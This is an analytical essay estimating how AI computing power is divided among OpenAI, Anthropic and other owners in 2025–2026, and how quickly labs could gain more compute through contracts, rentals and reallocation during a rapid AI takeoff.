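American companies owned between 71% and 95% of this. The lower figure counts only the five hyperscalers, so it leaves out CoreWeave, SpaceX and many smaller American owners. The upper figure counts everything not owned by Chinese companies, including chips owned by European cloud companies and most of the "sovereign AI" projects that other governments support.

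| Compute running worldwide | OpenAI's share of the world total | Share if US companies owned 95% | Share if US companies owned 71% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million H100e | 11% | 11% | 15% |
| 12 million H100e | 15% | 15% | 20% |

With 16 million H100e running, OpenAI had roughly 11% to 15% of American compute. Uncertainty about OpenAI's own chips widens the possible range to between 8% and 26%. Even at 26%, about three-quarters of American compute would be outside the largest project.

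These shares count OpenAI's whole operation, including the chips used to serve ChatGPT users. In 2025, about half of its compute, or roughly 0.9 million H100e, went to research and development. DeepMind may have had slightly more for research, about a million H100e, though the evidence from Alphabet's spending is weak. Counting only research and development, the largest American project had about 6% of the 16 million H100e running worldwide.

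All of this defines a country's compute by who owns the chips. Counting the chips on its soil instead could give a quite different total. Epoch AI doesn't track the location of every chip in its ownership data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many customers rent remotely. A chip that Oracle owns in Malaysia and rents to Tencent is American by ownership, Malaysian by location and Chinese by use.

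Ownership is a better basis than location for measuring pooling through contracts, because an American lab can rent a chip from its owner wherever the chip is. Location matters more if a government wants to seize chips or cut off their power. A share based on location would also have to leave out any chips OpenAI uses abroad.

### What changed in 2026

Epoch AI had not published equivalent estimates for the end of 2026 by early December, but spending suggests that Anthropic has nearly caught up with OpenAI. According to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI researcher Josh You, Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend about $50 billion in 2026.

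If each company's compute grew as fast as its spending, Anthropic would go from 68% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 to about 91% a year later. The true figure may be lower, because Anthropic paid high prices for capacity at short notice.

Two additions brought Anthropic close to OpenAI's 2025 total by the summer. Colossus 1 supplied about 0.28 million H100e, and Amazon's Indiana campus grew by about 0.2 million in the first half of the year. Added to the compute Anthropic already had, they make a total of about 1.7 million H100e, not counting any other new chips.

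SpaceXAI also gained compute, even though its parent, SpaceX, had begun renting some out. SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e in Memphis by the middle of 2026. Excluding Colossus 1, about 1.1 million remained for its own lab, or somewhat less after subtracting Anthropic's part of Colossus 2. Google rented about another 0.28 million starting in October, but SpaceX was still expanding the site.

### If OpenAI and Anthropic keep growing faster than the world

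The May 2026 projection by Epoch AI, which starts OpenAI and Anthropic at 20% of the world total, assumes that they quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share after *t* years is:

share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It reaches 40% after 2.4 years and 80% after 4.8. The starting point is reasonable, since the September estimates give the two labs 18% of 16 million H100e, or 24% of 12 million. The growth rates matter far more:

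| The two labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Time from 20% to 40% | Time from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 4.8 years |
| 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 years | 3.2 years |
| 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 years | 9.7 years |
| 3× | 3× | Never | Never |

Recent data suggest that the world total is growing a little more slowly than Epoch AI assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year.

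Slower growth in the world total would make the labs' share rise faster only if they could still quadruple their own compute. But they rent from the same supply, so a shortage of chips would probably slow them too.

The fourfold rate is also uncertain because it rests mainly on two years of growth at OpenAI. The estimates based on OpenAI's cloud bill imply that its compute grew only 3.2-fold in 2025, which would have barely raised its share of world compute, since the total tripled. OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027 would also mean slower growth. If it has 12 gigawatts by the end of that year, its power will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold before, although better chips would make its compute grow faster than its power.

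Some of the remaining compute will be hard to get. Other customers have reserved much of it under multi-year contracts, and companies that run open-weight models (ones anyone can download, such as DeepSeek's) are also bidding for chips. Google and Meta may want more for their own labs.

If the two labs did reach a very large share, they could no longer grow by taking compute from other users, and their growth would depend on how many new chips the world could make and pay for. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or about 3% of American GDP. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute every year from that point would require spending to more than double each year, even with chips providing more compute per dollar. From $1 trillion in 2027, spending would rise to more than $4 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly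 sped up economic growth.

If the projection came true and OpenAI kept its 2025 share of the two labs' compute, OpenAI alone would have about 48% of the world total.

### Dylan Patel's estimate

Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, expects faster concentration. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, an August 2026 interview, he said that about a third of the compute coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. He expected them to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027.

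His figures for power suggest a smaller share in 2026. He put OpenAI at two gigawatts at the start of the year and Anthropic at slightly less. He put both above five at the end, while the world added 30 gigawatts. If each lab finished just above five, they would have added a little over six gigawatts together, about a fifth of the world's new capacity. To reach 30%, each would have to end the year at about 6.5 gigawatts.

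Patel's main argument is that Anthropic can outbid cloud customers who earn less from the same compute. Compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year per megawatt, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million per megawatt from serving its models. A cloud customer running a free model might make only a small profit at the usual price.

That $50 million is plausible. Patel thinks labs use about 40% of their compute to serve customers and the rest for research and training. With that split, $50 million per megawatt of serving capacity is $20 million per megawatt overall, or $1.33 to $2 of revenue for every dollar of compute. Anthropic earned $1.72 in the third quarter, which is within that range. So it can outbid most companies for extra chips, but it has much less room to raise its offer for all of them at once.

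Patel expects the two labs to control most of the world's usable computing power by the end of 2028. He forecasts that the world will add 30, 50 and 70 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, 2027 and 2028. If the labs take 30% of the new capacity in 2026 and 45% in 2027, they need about 62% in 2028 to have half of what is added over the three years. A slightly smaller share in 2028 would be enough, because later chips do more computation per watt and the labs would have a larger share of those chips.

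He doubts that the labs could take 70% to 80% of new capacity in 2028 at close to current prices. They might have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, and even then Google, Meta or Amazon might not sell that much. Higher interest rates and local bans on data centres could also limit supply. A third of new compute in 2026 is therefore a reasonable upper estimate, while a majority of all compute by 2028 depends on several uncertain conditions turning out in the labs' favour.

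### What the market rewards

Companies that bring in more money from customers and investors have obtained more compute. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the end of 2025 to $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* by You and Bye (2026). In May, The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* put the two companies far ahead of all other AI start-ups in revenue.

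The lab with the most revenue doesn't always have the most compute. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached about $65 billion of annualised revenue and OpenAI around $40 billion, but Anthropic had started the year with much less compute than OpenAI. Labs have to reserve most capacity a year or more in advance, so the chips they have today depend partly on what they and their investors expected earlier.

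They also depend on how much risk a lab was willing to take. In an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel blamed Anthropic's shortage on the caution of Dario Amodei, who had held back on compute to avoid bankruptcy if revenue disappointed. Not all investors saw this as a mistake. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending had reduced demand for its shares, while Anthropic had shown discipline. A lab can therefore gain compute by taking more financial risk than its rivals, even if its researchers are no better.

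**A research lead may bring in no money.** A lab might have the best model but keep it private for safety testing or its own research. Patel gave the example of OpenAI and Anthropic holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026. Customers could compare only the released models, so competitors could catch up in sales while still behind in research. The labs that held back would then earn less per megawatt and have less money to bid for chips.

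A small lab with a promising new method may need a large experiment to prove that the method works, but it can't pay for one until customers or investors believe in it. Lenders are even less able to judge research, and they mostly look at contracts, revenue and the resale value of the chips.

**Revenue can still buy a research lead.** Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress depends on researchers' work and the compute for testing their ideas:

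rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling research compute with the same labour makes progress about 37% faster. A rival with half the compute would need about 76% more research labour, from people or AI systems, to keep up. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half when the calculation includes the growth in research compute.

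The exponents are assumptions, but the general point is convincing. Patel thinks labs are already moving compute from serving customers to research, because they value a better future model more than today's sales. That makes it hard to separate revenue from research for long. The market is most likely to misdirect compute when a lab has just made a discovery that its customers can't yet see.

**So far the money has gone to several rival labs at once.** OpenAI had 28% of the five labs' combined compute at the end of 2025. A year earlier, DeepMind had the largest share, at 29%. The estimates for 2024 are rough, but they show no sign of one lab pulling away from the rest. As a group, the five labs gained on everyone else in 2025, when their combined compute roughly quadrupled while the world total tripled.

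New contracts follow a similar pattern. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (2026) counts $730 billion for OpenAI and $672 billion for Anthropic. The tally is informal, includes capacity the labs may never take, and leaves out the chips Google and Meta buy for themselves. Still, it suggests the two leading buyers will remain close.

Suppliers have good reasons to keep it that way. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI has made its debt much riskier, whereas Amazon and Microsoft have large contracts with both labs. A second big customer also gives a supplier another buyer if the first one asks for a lower price.

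Patel thinks the forces concentrating compute in one lab are stronger. A lab with more users can spread the cost of training over more sales, and a lab with a slightly better model can charge much more when compute is scarce. It can then buy more compute and improve its model again. If that cycle were strong enough, one lab would eventually outbid all the others. In 2026 the cycle wasn't strong enough to keep OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, which started the year with about a third less compute but overtook OpenAI in revenue.

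## How fast contracts could move compute during a takeoff

Anthropic took most of 2026 to draw nearly level with OpenAI in compute. In a takeoff, a lab might have only a few months to do the same. Few contracts deliver compute that fast. Anthropic's first SpaceX chips arrived within weeks, but it will wait about 16 months for Nscale's.

### How long the deals take

A price per gigawatt-year makes contracts of different sizes easier to compare:

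price per GW-year = total payment ÷ (years × gigawatts)

Kobie (2026), in *Reports*, put Nscale's contract at $45 billion for 460 megawatts over six years, starting at the end of 2027. That is 45 ÷ (6 × 0.46), or $16.3 billion per gigawatt-year. Lambda's $35 billion contract with Anthropic is for roughly 350 megawatts (Slashdot, *Anthropic Signs $35 Billion Cloud Deal With Nvidia-Backed Lambda*, 2026) over six years (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia*). Volta's $10 billion contract also runs for six years (Stanciuc, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup*, 2026) and covers 121 megawatts in Norway (*Anthropic a signé un accord de 10 milliards $ sur six ans*, 2026).

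SpaceX's price is harder to estimate. Under the June terms, Anthropic paid $15 billion a year for Colossus 1, which Verdict puts at more than 300 megawatts, plus about 105,000 GPUs at Colossus 2. If those GPUs are Blackwells, they need about 220 megawatts more, which makes the price about $29 billion per gigawatt-year.

Most of the exit terms below come from Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, and from Cape Fear Advisors.

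| Customer and supplier | Signed | Time to first capacity | Length | Ways out | Price per GW-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, SpaceX | May 2026 | A few weeks | 3 years | 90 days' notice from either side, starting in early 2027 | About $29 billion |
| Anthropic, TPU lease with Broadcom's backstop | June 2026 | About 2 months | 5 years | Not published | Covers chips only |
| Anthropic, Amazon | April 2026 | Up to 8 months | 10 years | A serious breach that Amazon fails to fix | Only a minimum payment published |
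| Anthropic, Microsoft | November 2025 | About 12 months | 6½ years | A serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; any capacity it never delivers | Only a minimum payment published |
| Anthropic, Nscale | August 2026 | About 16 months | 6 years | Depends on Nscale raising the money | $16.3 billion |
| OpenAI, Oracle | Mid-2025 | About 18 months | 5 years | Not published | $13.3 billion |
| Anthropic, Lambda | August 2026 | Not published | 6 years | Ends almost entirely if Lambda can't lease the building | $16.7 billion |
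| Anthropic, Volta | August 2026 | Not published | 6 years | Not published | $13.8 billion |

The prices are only roughly comparable, because some capacities may include cooling and the newer chips do more work per watt.

Lead time depends mostly on how much of the capacity already existed when the customer signed. SpaceX's chips were already running. By mid-August, Epoch AI found that the first racks under the June TPU lease were being installed, but Anthropic had arranged to get the TPUs long before the lease. Amazon was already building for Anthropic, while Oracle and Nscale needed new sites.

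Installing chips takes up only a small part of the time needed to add compute. In May 2025 CoreWeave told investors that it took about three months from receiving hardware to earning money from it. Epoch AI notes that this had fallen to weeks by late 2025. The rest of the time is spent waiting for a building, a power connection and the chips themselves, so Anthropic typically buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

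Getting compute quickly is expensive. SpaceX charged Anthropic about twice what slower suppliers charge per gigawatt-year. Google, which waited about four months for the chips it rents from SpaceX, is paying roughly $48 billion per gigawatt-year if those chips are Blackwells. But a lab in a takeoff might need the chips only briefly. At Google's price, a gigawatt for three months would cost about $12 billion, less than Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

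### Moving chips from users to research

The fastest way for a lab to get more research compute is to shift it away from serving customers. Suppose a lab has 1.7 million H100e, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and splits them evenly between research and serving users, as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI did. Raising the research share to 80% would increase its research compute from 0.85 million to 1.36 million H100e, a 1.6-fold increase.

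An AI company could shift compute it already has away from customers in days or weeks, without any supplier's agreement. When xAI shut down eight Grok models in May 2026, it gave developers less than two weeks' notice. Anthropic had rationed Claude earlier that year without shutting anything down.

The lab would lose revenue, because its compute for serving users would fall from 0.85 million H100e to 0.34 million, a cut of 60%. If revenue fell in proportion, a lab earning $50 billion a year would lose $2.5 billion a month. The loss would probably be smaller at first, since a lab would cut off free users before paying ones and could raise its prices.

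Some customers would be harder to cut off. Kahn reports that Anthropic has been moving businesses from pay-as-you-go terms to multi-year deals with minimum spending, in return for lower prices. Those deals make revenue steadier, but Anthropic would risk breaking them if it stopped serving those customers. Businesses without such deals might leave once they lost service, and not come back if the takeoff stalled.

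Lower revenue could also reduce a lab's access to credit. Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of financing on request, but Zinner found that access depends partly on meeting revenue targets for the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always beaten them. A few weeks of rationing would barely affect a twelve-month total, but six months of rationing might reduce it noticeably.

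In Tadepalli's model, where progress rises with research compute to the power of 0.45, 1.6 times the compute makes progress about 24% faster if the number of researchers stays the same. In a takeoff, though, AI systems would do much of the research, and they run on the same chips. If the extra compute multiplied both the amount of AI labour and the number of experiments by 1.6, progress in the model would be 60% faster. The actual speedup should be between 24% and 60% while people still do part of the work.

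Some labs can shift less compute from serving customers to research than others. Less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Judging by that split, raising research's share to 80% would give Anthropic only about 1.2 times as much research compute.

How labs divide their compute between research and other uses could still change which lab is ahead in research compute. If Anthropic had put 80% of its compute into research at the end of 2025 while OpenAI stayed at 50%, Anthropic would have had 0.95 million H100e for research and OpenAI 0.87 million, without either lab signing a new contract.

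### Renting a working cluster

The next fastest way to add compute is to rent chips that are already running. A cluster the size of Colossus 1, at 300,000 H100e, would add about 18% to the example lab's total. If all of it went to research, the lab's research compute would grow by 35% from its original 0.85 million H100e. Judging by the SpaceX deal, the first chips could be usable within weeks and the rest within about two months.

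Such a cluster is hard to find. SpaceX had one to spare, but few other companies have had one, and many clouds were already sold out in April 2026. During a takeoff, buyers would probably take any unsold servers quickly, and owners with strong labs might not rent out their chips at all.

Waiting for other customers' contracts to expire would free very little, because most contracts are young. Suppose the world's stock of compute triples every year and customers rent all of it on five-year contracts that start when the chips do. The contracts that expire in the coming year cover chips installed between four and five years ago, which make up this share of today's stock:

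(1 ÷ 3)^4 − (1 ÷ 3)^5 = 0.8%

That is about 130,000 of the 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025, or less than half of Colossus 1. With three-year contracts, the share would be 7.4%, or about 1.2 million. Growth was less regular than this, many owners use their own chips, and some contracts are shorter, but the pattern holds because two-thirds of all running chips are less than a year old when supply triples every year.

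The largest known exception is the capacity SpaceX provides to Anthropic, which SpaceX could take back by about the end of May 2027. No other published contract would let a supplier take back so much running compute so soon without breaching it.

### New chips and new sites

New chips are the largest source of extra compute. If the world's stock starts at 16 million H100e and triples every year, it reaches about 21 million after three months. The five million added are three times the example lab's fleet. If the stock instead grew 2.6-fold a year, as Epoch AI estimated in November 2026, it would still gain 4.3 million in those three months.

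Most of these chips already have a customer, which may be the lab itself. If the lab's compute has quadrupled every year, as OpenAI's did, it should grow by about 41% in a quarter, or 0.7 million H100e. That is more than twice the compute of Colossus 1, and it would come from deliveries the lab has already arranged.

To get more chips, the lab would have to find unclaimed ones or buy another customer's place in the queue. If a tenth of the quarter's new chips were still unclaimed, bidders worldwide would be competing for about 0.5 million H100e. The lab would also need somewhere to put the chips it bought.

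Anthropic has partly prepared for this. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it reserves buildings and power early and puts off ordering the chips "until our specific compute needs are more certain", as Cape Fear Advisors quotes from the prospectus. A lab with an empty, powered building can use new chips within weeks of their delivery. However, the lab has to pay rent before it needs the space, and the building is of little use if the chip makers have sold out.

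New sites are the slowest way to add compute. Epoch AI points out that an empty plot is no substitute for one with a large power connection, permits and equipment on order. Anthropic and Fluidstack therefore went to several developers that already controlled such sites, so that work on all five sites could proceed at the same time. This adds more capacity in a given period but does little to shorten the wait for the first building. Even the developers trying to build fastest for OpenAI needed more than a year.

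Smaller suppliers may also fail to deliver. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money for its site. Elon Musk wrote in October 2026 that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from businesses other than AI data centres. He rents out chips himself, so he had an interest in customers believing this. Lenders were arranging $63 billion for Anthropic's TPUs at about that time, but with Broadcom's support, which a young cloud company can't count on.

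### Paying a tenant to leave

A lab that can't find available chips could pay another customer to give up some of theirs. The simplest way is a sublease, in which the original customer keeps its contract and lets the lab use the chips. Or the supplier could end the old contract and sign a new one with the lab. Either arrangement needs everyone involved to agree.

Suppose a tenant rents 300,000 H100e at $3 an hour each, or $0.66 billion a month, and earns $1.72 for every dollar it spends on compute, as Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. A lab that wants those chips must pay the rent and replace the tenant's $0.47 billion monthly margin, for a total of at least $1.13 billion a month. If the tenant makes only 10% on its compute, the total falls to about $0.72 billion. The lab should therefore start with the least profitable tenants, who are mostly not frontier labs.

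Those prices hold only if tenants don't know that a takeoff has begun. Once they knew, many would hold out for more, and rival labs would bid too.

Contract terms often bar a customer from transferring its capacity without the supplier's consent, and the supplier may run a competing lab. Lenders could also object, since a bank that accepted Microsoft's promise to pay may not accept a start-up's instead. SemiAnalysis found some customers subletting in April, so these obstacles don't block every transfer, but most large contracts are private and their terms are hard to check.

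Buying the cloud company wouldn't get round them. The new owner would normally have to honour the contracts it came with.

Doubling the example lab's compute at $6 per H100e-hour would cost about $22 billion for three months or $89 billion for a year. Anthropic had $131 billion before its share sale raised another $81.3 billion, so it could easily afford three months. A year would be much harder, because it already owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 and would lose revenue if it also rationed customers' access.

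Borrowing the difference could be slow. Besides Google's financing, Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion from Amazon, but Zinner reports that Amazon releases this $5 billion at a time as the two companies reach milestones for computing capacity. This arrangement suits a planned expansion better than a sudden one.

A lab that has only used Nvidia GPUs can't do much with a cluster of TPUs at short notice. But AI systems good enough to cause a takeoff might adapt the lab's software to TPUs in weeks, so this limit could weaken during a takeoff.

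A lab would need 150 agreements to collect 300,000 H100-equivalents from tenants with 2,000 each. It would end up with many small clusters in different places.

Training one model across several sites is difficult but possible. Usually, each site trains a copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine what the copies have learned. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that OpenAI and Google had already used several data centres to train GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5. Newer methods can let sites synchronise less often, in some cases by a factor of 500. INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model, was trained over the internet with synchronisation only once every 38 minutes.

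Models trained this way had scored worse than others of similar size, and Kryś and colleagues are unsure whether the method can keep up with frontier training. But much of the work in a takeoff would be separate experiments and automated researchers running in parallel, which don't need one large cluster. Scattered sites therefore limit the size of the largest training run much more than the total amount of research.

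### Breaking a contract

A supplier could also cut off its tenant, sell the capacity to the lab and pay damages. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how a court would calculate the damages.

American courts usually try to put the injured customer where it would have been if the supplier had kept its promise. Suppose a cloud company rents out 300,000 H100e at $3 an hour each, with a year left on the contract, and a lab offers $10. The cloud company would gain $18.4 billion over the year by switching. But if $10 is now the market price, its old customer would have to pay $18.4 billion more for replacement chips and could claim that amount as damages. This would cancel the cloud company's gain, and the breach would also antagonize the customer.

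Commercial contracts, however, often cap the damages either side can owe, for instance at one year's fees. Here that would be $7.9 billion, so the cloud company would keep $10.5 billion of its gain. Some contracts lift the cap when a company breaks them deliberately. The caps in the big compute contracts are not public, so outsiders can't tell how well those contracts protect Anthropic or OpenAI.

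Money might not make up for the loss anyway. If no replacement chips were available, the tenant's main loss would be its place in the AI race, and courts are reluctant to award profits that are hard to prove. The tenant would do better to ask a judge to order the supplier to keep serving it. Judge Lin suspended the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic within a month, which suggests that a court can act quickly in an emergency, but even a month would be a third of a three-month takeoff.

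The lab making the offer would also take a risk, since persuading a company to break its contract can be unlawful. In 1985 a Texas jury told the oil company Texaco to pay about $10.5 billion for luring Getty Oil away from an agreement with Pennzoil. Texaco went into bankruptcy and later settled for $3 billion.

Anthropic pays its three big clouds only as they deliver capacity, according to Sean, so a supplier that stopped delivering would also lose those payments at once, while a court might take years to decide what damages it owed. A supplier would have the strongest reason to break a contract if its own lab wanted the compute, or if it were under a government order that protected it from claims.

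Chips can also change hands when the tenant defaults. Broadcom could take over Anthropic's TPU lease without moving the racks. But if the racks were in a Fluidstack building and Fluidstack then missed its rent, Google might have the right to take over the building. Broadcom and Google would probably cooperate, since both want TPUs in use. Even so, resolving a default of that size in a few weeks would be unusually fast.

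### Three months, one year or three years

Estimates of how long a takeoff would last vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI that could do 20% of the mental work in the economy and AI that could do all of it. He put the chance that this would take less than three years at about 50%, less than one year at 25%, and less than three months at 10%. In the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, about nine months pass between an AI that outperforms the best programmers and superintelligence.

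In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate a chance of about 60% that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year. Their calculation holds compute fixed. If they are right, a takeoff doesn't have to wait for new data centres, and the labs could have to run most of it on the chips they start with.

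These figures are informed guesses, but they make it reasonable to plan for a takeoff lasting anywhere from a few months to several years. The table shows what the example lab could have at the end of a three-month or one-year takeoff. It assumes that the lab immediately starts using 80% of its compute for research and that its existing contracts keep quadrupling its compute every year.

| Research compute (million H100e) | Three months | One year |
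|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Moving chips from users | +0.51 | +0.51 |
| Deliveries under earlier contracts | +0.56 | +4.08 |
| Contracts signed during the takeoff | +0.30 | +1.10 |
| At the end | 2.22 | 6.54 |

In the three-month takeoff, the lab rents one cluster the size of Colossus 1. In the one-year takeoff, it also signs a deal like Amazon's in the first weeks and gets nearly a gigawatt, perhaps 0.8 million H100e, by the eighth month. Both assumptions are generous, since several labs would compete for the same chips. Even so, new contracts provide only about a fifth of the growth in either case.

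In a three-month takeoff, the lab's most important decision would be how many users to cut off to free up compute. New sites and most new orders would arrive too late, and the 90 days' notice in SpaceX's contracts would take up the whole period. A rental agreed in the first week would help for most of the period, but one agreed after a month of negotiation and delivered over two months would barely help. A lab that wanted the option of extra compute would have to arrange it in advance, for instance by paying a cloud company for the right to take over a cluster.

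**Over one year**, earlier contracts matter most, because they supply nearly three-quarters of the growth. Their deliveries should be fairly dependable. Cape Fear Advisors found that only $4.3 billion of the $69.8 billion Anthropic then expected to pay in the year to September 2027 depended on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits, or came under a contract that either side could already end. That seems to leave out the SpaceX contracts, whose notice periods open during the year. SpaceX could therefore shift a large block of compute from Anthropic to its own lab, or to OpenAI, halfway through the takeoff.

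In a takeoff shorter than a year, contracts signed beforehand largely determine how much compute each lab controls. Each lab still decides how much of that compute goes to research, and this choice can increase its research compute by more than any rental it could realistically find.

An agreement between two labs could also change the ranking immediately. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had four times as much compute as Colossus 1 supplied. If it had joined a shared project with OpenAI then, the project would have had 2.9 million H100e. The chips could have stayed where they were, and the companies could have kept paying the same suppliers the same amounts. The obstacles would be the companies' rivalry and competition law, but a government that feared losing the race might help overcome both.

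**In a three-year takeoff**, the market has time to move compute. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year, it would grow 27-fold, and the chips running at the start would be only 4% of the final stock. If existing contracts covered all the chips due in the first 15 months, the stock would have grown about fourfold by the end of that period, and roughly 85% of the final total would arrive later. Even if the stock only doubled every year, about 70% would arrive after the first 15 months.

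Labs have already claimed some of that later supply, since Anthropic's contracts run as far as 2045 and Oracle is building for OpenAI through 2028. But many of these claims can still fall through, including $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments. A lab that pulled ahead in the first year of a long takeoff could outbid its rivals for sites they had been counting on, much as Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion when OpenAI dropped it. Lenders would also have seen a year of results by then, and could decide which labs to fund for the rest of the takeoff.
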